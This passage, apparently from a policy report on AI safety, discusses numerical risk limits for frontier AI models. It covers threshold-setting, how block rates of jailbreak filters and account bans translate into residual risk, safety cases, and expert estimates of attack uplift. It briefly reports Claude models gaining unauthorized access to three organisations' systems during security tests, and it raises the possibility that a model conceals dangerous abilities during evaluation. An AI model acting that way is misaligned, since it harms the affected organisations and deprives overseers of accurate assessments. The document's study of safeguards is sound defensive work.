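Campos and colleagues show how a developer could turn a risk tolerance into thresholds its staff can test. The developer sets the tolerance, models the route to harm step by step, and estimates the probability of each step. From this risk model it derives the paired thresholds that Stelling and colleagues looked for: a risk threshold, such as a score on hacking tasks, and a control threshold, such as a maximum number of jailbroken conversations per month. If a model reaches the risk threshold and the developer can't meet the control threshold, the developer must pause development until it can.

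Campos and colleagues give a fictional example using Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must protect it at RAND's security level 3 to keep the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Any two of the score, the security level and the risk tolerance determine the third. A developer with a stricter tolerance would need stronger security at the same score, or the same security at a lower score. They add that few safeguards against the gravest risks exist at present, so in practice the level of control is often fixed and the developer can stay within its tolerance only by limiting the model's capabilities.

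To link test scores to probabilities, Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would make up the test, so its score would be tied to an estimate of risk from the start, unlike the scores of most existing tests. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that such links between capability and risk remain hard to establish with current methods.

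The example is also incomplete as a rule for release, because it covers only theft of the weights, and paying customers could also misuse a strong hacking model. A developer would need a second control threshold for its filters and monitoring, and would have to divide the permitted 1% between theft and misuse by customers. The proposal allows for this by treating the tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities and the scenarios they make possible.

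Koessler and colleagues use the limit mainly at an earlier stage, to set capability thresholds. In their proposal, a developer models the routes to harm and sets its thresholds at the capabilities where a model without safeguards would bring the risk to the limit, such as 0.2% a year. They think companies often consider only whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and not how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict if, for example, few people who want to cause the harm could get access to the model.

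Under both proposals, most of the debate would happen before the model exists. Campos and colleagues want developers to set the tolerance and the pairs of thresholds before the final training run, using forecasts of what the model will be able to do. The developer would then only have to measure the model and look for unexpected dangers. Its staff would set the limits months before a launch date could influence their choice.

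#### Tiers, and risks that resist numbers

Caputo and colleagues prefer several risk tiers to a single limit between models a developer may release and those it may not. The tiers might run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable", each with a range of expected harm and safeguards chosen in advance. A developer whose model landed in a high tier could add safeguards until the estimated risk fell into a lower one. If no safeguards were enough, the developer could not deploy the model.

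Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to choose the safeguards. Under a risk budget, the developer picks any mix that brings risk down to an acceptable level, and auditors check the result. In their hypothetical example, one measure reduces successful attempts by 10% at a cost of $500,000, and a developer could compare it with cheaper ones. Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe particular safeguards for each tier, whatever they cost. They think the prescriptive approach may be better while the science of safeguards is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk. They give protecting model weights from theft as an example of a safeguard worth requiring regardless of cost.

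Their memo is the most explicit of the three about where numerical estimates may not work. For cybersecurity, they think estimates of likelihood and severity are realistic, because small attacks on weak systems will probably come before large ones on strong systems, and existing reporting schemes will record many of them. For other risks, the error bars may be too wide. In that case, a developer would describe a set of representative scenarios and treat each full scenario as the highest tier and partial versions of it as lower tiers. If that proved impossible, the developer would fall back on capability thresholds.

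Loss of control is hard to quantify and may be among the most severe risks, so this fallback could apply the loosest kind of rule to the gravest harm. Campos and colleagues set a numerical limit even for risks that are hard to quantify, by capping the probability of a scenario described in words. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the probability that someone damages critical infrastructure with a language model's help. A scenario at that limit would happen about once a decade, and the example doesn't specify how much damage counts. But anyone could still ask a developer whether it thinks the probability is above or below 10%, and on what evidence.

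#### Who should choose

All three groups think public authorities should set the limit, because the people who would suffer the harm mostly don't profit from the model. They differ somewhat on what to do until that happens. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with limits now. Campos and colleagues want companies to publish a tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. Caputo and colleagues worry more that companies will "simply dictate to society" how much risk it bears, and want governments and independent institutions to build the expertise to decide.

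A regulator could choose a numerical limit by looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copying a limit from another industry, or weighing costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries. They think AI may need cost-benefit analysis, though it is harder, since AI's benefits may not be comparable with those of any other industry. They say the regulator should count benefits when it sets the limit, and can set a higher limit for larger benefits. This differs from letting a developer cite benefits to exceed a limit already in force. Caputo and colleagues would leave benefits out for now, because nobody can yet say how likely a given model is to help cure cancer, or how to compare economic growth with deaths in a terrorist attack.

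### How aviation and nuclear regulators state a limit

Limits in older industries consist of an event, a frequency and a unit of exposure. Campos and colleagues convert the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours to one per 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. The upper limit in the British nuclear industry is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for a member of the public per year of plant operation. Meeting either limit requires a risk estimate in the same units, so an operator's promise to be careful is not enough.

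An aircraft maker compares its design directly with a numerical limit on risk. American nuclear regulators also consult their safety goals when deciding whether to impose a new requirement on existing plants. Koessler and colleagues would similarly use a limit to set capability thresholds.

Many regulators also distinguish the risk to an individual from the risk of many deaths in one event. Koessler and colleagues report that a common limit for an individual is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death per year. Applied to about 8 billion people, that limit would permit 8,000 expected deaths a year, which is equivalent to a 0.8% yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. For a single event that kills 1,000 people, the probabilities that regulators accept range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. A regulator who applied the individual limit to AI would therefore accept a probability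 of a million deaths thousands of times higher than the most lenient of these rules accepts for a thousand deaths.

The limits for 1,000 deaths vary by a factor of 100,000, which also shows that copying a limit from another industry doesn't settle the number. Some of the difference comes from how strongly each regulator wants to avoid large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the permitted yearly probability falls by a factor of 100 each time the number of deaths rises by a factor of 10. An accident that kills 10 people is allowed a probability of 1 in 100,000, and one that kills 1,000 people a probability of 1 in a billion. Extended to a million deaths, far more than its makers had in mind, the same formula would set a limit of 1 in a quadrillion, and no one could show that an AI model met it.

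#### Where the comparison breaks down

Aviation engineers can check their risk estimates against a long record of flights and accidents. Maritime regulators even used aviation's figures to decide how much benefit justifies the risk of one death, because aviation had good statistics and an excellent safety record. AI developers have no such record. Showing at the 95% confidence level that the yearly probability of an AI-assisted mass attack is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 years without such an attack.

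Nuclear engineers face a milder version of this problem, since large accidents are rare for them too. They break an accident into a sequence of smaller failures and estimate how likely each one is. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. This method works best where the smaller failures happen often enough to count. AI developers can count jailbreaks and, in cybersecurity, minor attacks, but they have far fewer events to count for biological weapons.

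The comparison is weaker still for deliberate attacks. An engine part's failure rate last year is a reasonable guide to next year's. Past attacks are a less reliable guide to future ones, because attackers look for the weakest point in the safeguards and one of them can publish a jailbreak that thousands of others use the next day. Regulators could respond by requiring a new risk estimate whenever someone finds a serious jailbreak. Caputo and colleagues recommend reassessing released models when the threat changes, including when a new group of skilled attackers appears.

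The worst case for AI may also be much larger. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. The harm from a pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system would not be confined to a fixed area. Stelling and colleagues note that other industries improved by learning from accidents, which is impossible if the first accident is irreversible. They add that an advanced model, unlike an aircraft part, might conceal dangerous abilities during tests.

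These differences weigh against copying the methods and the particular numbers, but the reason for having a limit still holds. The size of the worst case strengthens it, because a regulator who cannot wait for accidents to show that a rule was too loose has more need to decide in advance how much risk is too much.

### The dispute over using numbers

The main argument against numerical limits is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to apply them. Koessler and colleagues, who favour limits, regard this as the chief weakness of limits. Past incidents provide little data, so the estimates rest on risk models and expert opinion. The information is also split between companies, which know what their AI models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

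Giving risk estimates as ranges is a partial answer. Suppose the limit is 0.2% a year and a developer's best estimate is 0.1%, with a plausible range from 0.02% to 0.5%. The model passes if the developer compares the best estimate with the limit, and fails if it uses the top of the range. Under a rule based on the top of the range, uncertainty counts against the developer, which gives it a reason to fund better research or add safeguards. Caputo and colleagues similarly propose safety buffers that would be larger where measurement is poorer and where the risk tier is higher. However, if the range ran from 0.001% to 10%, a rule based on its top would block almost any model, and a regulator would need to accept that or use another kind of test.

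A figure such as 0.2% can also seem more precise than it is, because readers may forget that it rests on guesses about how many people want to commit an attack. This is a good reason to publish the guesses with the figure and to treat the limit as accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. An analyst who can't distinguish 0.1% from 0.2% may still be able to distinguish 0.1% from 10%. Verbal ratings, such as the "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" that Anthropic used, contain the same uncertainty but make it less visible. Developers that avoid numbers are still deciding how much risk to accept, since every release carries some probability of harm.

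The objection that developers will manipulate their risk estimates is harder to answer. A limit gives a company a strong reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty leaves plenty of room to do so. Koessler and colleagues warn that such an estimate could have "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators check the estimates, require outside assessors, or assign each step of a scenario to a different assessor. For a biological attack, separate people would estimate the effect on planning, acquisition, production and the later stages, so none of them could steer the total towards the limit.

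Dividing the work among assessors helps less if they all err in the same direction. If the probability of each of five steps is underestimated by a fifth, the product is only about a third of what it should be. Assessors chosen and paid by the developer might well share such a bias. Having independent assessors is therefore more important than having a different assessor for each step, and a regulator that wants to rely on the estimates will probably have to produce some of its own, which takes money and expertise.

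Even so, without a numerical limit, people under pressure usually relax the standard instead of adjusting the estimates. A committee that must find risk "acceptable" can change what it counts as acceptable without leaving any trace. With a fixed limit, it has to change the estimate, and a reviewer can ask why an input fell from 10% in March to 2% in June. A numerical limit would not have relieved the pressure that Holden Karnofsky felt under Anthropic's old policy, but it would have left a record of how staff responded to it.

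Companies also have a legal reason to avoid numerical limits. Under California's law, a developer that publishes a limit and exceeds it can be fined, and a plaintiff could quote the limit in court after a disaster. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may create liability, and reply that this is the accountability the policies exist to provide. They are right in principle, but this doesn't give any single company a reason to go first. A limit set by a regulator would avoid that problem because it would expose every developer equally. The rule could also require a developer whose estimate rose above the limit to tell the regulator, and penalize it for hiding the estimate or continuing without permission.

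Koessler and colleagues propose a version of this in which the limit informs a decision but does not dictate it. A company that crossed the limit could have to run more thorough tests, or notify its board or the regulator, either of which might have a veto. Until risk estimates improve, they would treat the limit as one consideration alongside capability thresholds, expert judgement and principles of safe design. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lenient, if it has good reason to doubt the estimates or if the capabilities bring substantial benefits.

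This makes a limit much easier for companies to accept, but also much easier to set aside. A company could announce a limit of 0.2%, estimate the risk at 0.5%, and release the model because it distrusts the estimate. For the limit to constrain releases, the company would have to publish the estimate and its reasons for going ahead, and someone outside the company would need the power to reject them. The company would also have to distrust low estimates as readily as high ones, because estimates too unreliable to stop a release are also too unreliable to justify it.

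## How safeguard tests are turned into estimates of residual risk

Anyone who applies a limit on residual risk needs an estimate to compare with it, and safeguard tests supply only part of that estimate. For attacks that people carry out with a model's help, the expected harm that the model adds each year is

N × (1 − e) × (p1 − p0) × D

where D is the harm from one successful attack. The other terms give the added risk from the earlier formula, in which N people try in a year, safeguards stop a share e of them, and the model's full help raises each person's chance of success from p0 to p1.

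### Which links are measured and which are guessed

| Link | Main evidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people who try (N) | Past attacks, banned accounts, intelligence | Guessed |
| Share who get past the safeguards (1 − e) | Attack tests, bounties, tests of account bans | Partly measured |
| Chance of success without the model (p0) | Past attacks, expert opinion | Guessed for biology, somewhat better for cybercrime |
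| Uplift (p1 − p0) | Controlled trials, test scores that experts interpret | Measured on substitute tasks, then guessed |
| Harm per success (D) | Past disasters and attacks | Guessed, especially for unprecedented attacks |

Developers know the second link best because they can pay people to attack the safeguards and record what happens. They know much less about N. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). A count of such cases is neither a minimum nor a maximum for N, because it leaves out everyone the monitoring missed and may include people with innocent purposes.

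Researchers can test uplift by giving a model to one group of novices and withholding it from another. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small trial that did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Novices with the model did somewhat better on tasks related to making weapons, but even the best plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Today's models are far stronger, so that result is out of date, but it is still hard to interpret because the trial measured the quality of plans, and someone has to guess how often a better plan would lead to a working weapon.

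Because the links are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the estimate by the same factor. If the true number of attackers is ten times the assumed number, the estimate is ten times too low, even if the developer measured its filters perfectly.

### Why a block rate is not residual risk

A 95% block rate measures how a filter handles single attempts, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

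Account bans lower an attacker's chance of eventually getting through. If each blocked attempt also carries a 50% chance of a permanent ban, then on any attempt the attacker has a 5% chance of getting through, a 47.5% chance of losing the account and a 47.5% chance of being able to try again. The chance of getting through before being banned is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%.

| Filter blocks | Attackers who get through in one try | In 20 tries, no bans | In 20 tries, with bans |
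|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of attempts | 5% | 64% | 10% |
| 99% of attempts | 1% | 18% | 2% |

The 95% filter with bans therefore stops more attackers than the 99% filter without bans, although anyone comparing only the block rates would choose the 99% filter.

The estimated risk is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, multiplied by the number of attackers and by how much the model's help raises each one's chance of success. Suppose that 50 people a year seek help with an attack, and that the model's help raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. If each person tries 20 times and no one is banned, the estimate is about 0.032 added attacks a year, or one in 31 years. With bans, it is about 0.0048, or one in 210 years. Mistaking the 5% of attempts that get through for the share of attackers who do would give 0.0025, or one in 400 years.

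This model assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that everyone gives up after 20 attempts, that one success provides all the help an attacker needs, and that nobody returns after a ban. None of these assumptions can be relied on. Suppose that one attacker in twenty has a technique that always works and the others have nothing. Testers would still record a 95% block rate, but only 5% of attackers would ever get through, however often they tried. If one of the successful attackers then published the technique, every attacker could get through. The same block rate is therefore compatible with almost any share of attackers getting through.

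Bans also work only as well as the checks on new accounts. In the example, an attacker who could use five accounts in turn would succeed about 39% of the time, and one with ten accounts about 63%, which is nearly the same as with no bans. The assumption that one success is enough, however, overstates the risk, because an attacker who needs ten separate pieces of help has a much harder task, as an earlier example showed.

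### From hours of attack to yearly risk

These examples use the number of tries as a proxy for persistence, which a developer can measure more directly as time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could turn the time that testers need into an estimate of yearly risk. The threat it considers is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

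Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a malicious user would ask. The developer then pays a red team to try to get past its safeguards and obtain answers. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The scores are used to plot a curve for each tester that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled.

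The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.

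Next, the developer estimates the risk with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. In each case the risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. If an attacker makes Q useful requests a day, a project that needs r requests takes r/Q days with the unprotected assistant. Safeguards add E(r) days of work to get the same answers. The attacker therefore reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days, by which time many attackers may have given up. The model's contribution is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

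Safeguards can reduce risk just by delaying attackers. Suppose that five people a year make an attempt, and that anyone who finishes the work has a 2% chance of success. The work takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant, 120 days with a protected one and 200 days with none. If 70% of attackers would persist for 20 days, 10% for 120 days and 4% for 200 days, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.07 a year with the unprotected assistant, 0.01 with the protected one and 0.004 with none. The safeguards have removed about 91% of the added risk, although anyone patient enough can get past them. If the work took only 110 days without an assistant, an attacker would gain nothing by using the protected one. Clymer and colleagues note that experts could settle such clear cases without a numerical model.

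Only one of the seven inputs, E(r), comes directly from the safeguard tests. Experts use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to help estimate Q and the success curve for the unprotected assistant. They estimate the other four (the number of attempts, the damage, the time attackers will spend and the success curve without AI) mostly by judgement. These judgements can greatly change the estimate of risk. If 20% rather than 10% of attackers in the example would persist for 120 days, the added risk would rise from 0.006 to 0.016 attacks a year, even if every test result stayed the same.

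Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this calculation and concede that some are false. For example, they assume that attempts are independent, that the number of attempts is fixed, and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They argue that a developer can compensate with conservative inputs, but the safety margins multiply. If a developer set each of five multiplied inputs three times too high, the estimate would be 243 times too high and could block a model that posed little risk, a danger Clymer and colleagues call "crying wolf".

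### The safety case built on the estimate

The UK AI Security Institute, some of whose staff worked on this safety case, has also published general guidance. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, list the safeguards it will use, gather evidence on how well they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It also recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence, but it does not specify how much evidence is sufficient. The institute's later article, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents the safety case as one way to find thresholds for measured safeguard performance that correspond to a given level of risk.

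In the safety case, the developer must argue that its assistant does not increase risk above a threshold, T. Clymer and colleagues suggest setting T so that the protected model is about as risky as a less capable unprotected model, which makes T a numerical form of a return standard.

Besides the calculation itself, the developer must support ten smaller claims. For example, it must argue that the assistant could add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route, that the test requests represent that route, that its testers are more skilled than novice attackers, and that it will correct a dangerous deployment within a month. An auditor could check the evidence for some of these claims, such as how the developer pays its testers. For several others, including the claims that the requests are representative and that the inputs are conservative, the main or only evidence is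 "expert assessment".

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that high confidence in an overall claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. If a developer is 95% sure of each of ten independent claims, it can be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. The figure could be as high as 95% if doubts about the claims overlap completely, or as low as 50% if they never overlap. At 60%, the developer lacks the assurance that the structured argument was meant to give, though the chance that risk exceeds the threshold may be lower than 40%, since caution elsewhere may offset a false claim.

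Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, draw on safety engineering to argue that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a finished model. They trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describe them as records that engineers keep from the start of development until a system is retired. An aircraft engine, they point out, is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step in the argument for its safety. An AI developer could similarly have to explain why it did or didn't remove weapons research from the training data.

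The criticism applies only partly to the safety case for misuse. Clymer and colleagues require testing to continue for as long as the assistant is on sale, so their argument does not end at release. But they take the dangerous model as given. Training the model to know less about weapons would lower p1, which would help even against an attacker who defeated every filter.

### Estimating uplift from test scores

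Safeguard tests cannot show how much an attacker gains once the filters have failed. Researchers have tried to estimate this gain by asking experts to interpret models' scores on capability tests. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group already inside a large company's systems develops and deploys malware.

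They chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, experts estimated the group's chance of success with the help of a language model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They started from a 25% chance of success without a model, an estimate by professional forecasters in another study. The experts had 15 minutes per task to write down an estimate, discuss it with the other experts in their group, and revise it.

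Experts estimated that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they estimated 40–65%. Leading models now far exceed that level, so the second range is more relevant.

The two groups of experts disagreed. Group A thought that a model able to solve difficult technical challenges would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while Group B thought that isolated puzzles revealed little about real malware development, which involves many connected problems. For the fourth task, the final estimates in Group A were between 55% and 60%, and both estimates in Group B were 33%. Group A's average uplift over the 25% baseline was about four times Group B's.

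In this small pilot, seven of the twenty experts whom Murray and colleagues invited answered every question they were asked to consider, and the team excluded two of those seven because they had misunderstood the question. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. More experts and more time would probably remove some of the noise, but might not resolve the groups' disagreement about whether the test is relevant to real attacks at all. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more tests of the same kind won't help, and recommend measuring the steps of an attack more directly.

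Murray and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the attacker could already use the model's abilities, through a jailbreak or by having its weights. Their figures therefore describe uplift before safeguards. If 10% of criminal groups got past the safeguards, the average chance of success on the fourth task would be about 28% on Group A's estimates and 26% on Group B's. Both figures are close to the baseline, but the added risk differs by a factor of four.

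*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models whole attacks, estimating the risk in a set of scenarios without AI and then with it. It connects the steps of each scenario in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, and samples from it at random to get a range for the total risk. It also separates AI's effect on how well attacks work from its effect on how many there are. The second effect matters for safeguards because N rises if a model makes attacks cheap enough to attract new attackers. For biological threats, Halstead and Righetti (2025) estimated what hypothetical results from tests and uplift trials would imply for catastrophic risk.

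Because experts who understand both weapons and AI are scarce and expensive, some researchers now use language models to simulate them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes promising evidence that the simulated experts' estimates correlate highly with human estimates or known answers. It also reports that simulated experts are unreliable in some respects, and recommends the same structured process of estimating, comparing and revising that human panels use. A high correlation with human experts is limited reassurance, because estimates that were always ten times too high could still correlate perfectly with accurate ones. Such a correlation also can't settle a dispute like the one between Groups A and B, because neither group's answer is known to be right.

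### Automated testing

The best recent progress has been in measuring how hard safeguards are to defeat. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the automated jailbreak-finding system mentioned earlier with the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to attack the same biological-weapons classifiers. It covers bounties that ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026, and pairs each of eight bounty questions with three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

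Such a system would make it practical for a developer using Clymer and colleagues' method to repeat the tests with every new classifier. It would also help keep the measure current after release, when the developer needs to notice a weakness before attackers exploit it.

But the result also casts doubt on estimates based on human effort. If a machine can find in two days what skilled people find in months, an attacker with similar tools might need far less time than a human red team's curve suggests. Anthropic's system may have had knowledge or computing power that a novice would lack, and the announcement does not specify either. Eight questions are also a small sample of what an attacker might ask. Anthropic compared the attackers with each other and did not publish how much help either obtained, so the result is evidence about the quality of the test, not the size of e.

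Anthropic is cautious about what safeguard tests can guarantee. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says the company will keep its protections rigorous but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

### What the estimates leave out

Tests of filters do not measure the risk from stolen weights, and the AI Security Institute's guidance excludes theft from its scope. Leaving out theft can greatly understate the risk. For example, an unprotected model might add 4.9 percentage points to the yearly risk of an attack, and safeguards might reduce this to about 0.1 points. A 2% chance each year that the same attackers obtain the weights would then add about another 0.1 points, doubling the total. The developer also can't withdraw stolen weights, so the added risk continues in later years.

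Attacks discovered after release are harder to leave out of an estimate, because some are certain to occur. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which someone finds a universal jailbreak and all the safeguards fail at once. With their example inputs, risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because novices need time to complete a project, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time. They acknowledge that the one-month figure is arbitrary and that such a response would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if it becomes widely known.

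The month starts when the developer notices the problem, and the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers lasted eleven months. In the example safety case, the developer argues that its safeguards will stay in place because of its own procedures and because no outsider can remove them. Neither would have ruled out a gap like this one, which came from inside the company.

Some harms involve no attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems. Without an attacker, N is zero, so the misuse formula gives no added risk. An estimate for such incidents would need different inputs, such as how often a model attempts a harmful action and how often monitoring stops it in time.

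The method also covers only the attackers the developer considers. Clymer and colleagues' example deals with novices, and the developer has to argue separately that its assistant would not significantly help anyone else. The scientists Anthropic blocked in September would not count as novices. People with relevant training may need fewer answers from the model, so the same filter would delay them less.

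### Whether the uncertainty is narrower than the gap between the standards

In the earlier comparison of the four standards, the return standard allowed a model to add 0.05 percentage points to yearly risk, the fixed limit 0.1 points, and the comparative standard 0.5 points. The reduction standard allowed the most dangerous model to add up to 0.79 points, about 16 times as much as the return standard.

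The uncertainty in the estimates is probably wider. Suppose the plausible range spans a factor of ten for the number of attackers, ten for the share who get past the safeguards, and four for uplift, as it did between Murray's two groups. If the errors are independent, the product spans a factor of about 35, so a best estimate of 0.1 points could mean anything from about 0.02 to 0.6 points. The low figure would meet the return standard, and the high one would fail the comparative standard. If the errors all lie in the same direction, the product spans a factor of 400. The first two ranges are illustrative, but a developer would need much better evidence than any yet published to show that they are smaller.

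The standards do not all need the whole chain, however. A reduction standard depends only on the share of added risk that the safeguards remove, so N and D drop out of the calculation. They also drop out of a return standard that compares the protected model with an unprotected model at the capability threshold, provided that both would attract the same attackers and the harm from a success would be the same. The developer then has to show only that

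(1 − e) × uplift from the new model ≤ uplift from a model at the threshold

Checking risk against a fixed limit requires an estimate of every link in the chain that leads to harm, including the number of attackers. That is a practical reason to prefer the return standard for now, though its result depends on whether risk at the threshold was rightly judged acceptable.

The earlier filter example shows what developers could decide under that rule with current evidence. Suppose the new model gives ten times as much uplift as a model at the threshold, so that at most 10% of attackers may get through. If experts' estimates of that ratio differ by a factor of four, from 5 to 20, the permitted share could be anywhere from 20% to 5%. Without bans, the 95% filter lets 64% of attackers through and fails on every expert's estimate. With bans, it lets about 10% through, which passes on some experts'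 estimates and fails on others.
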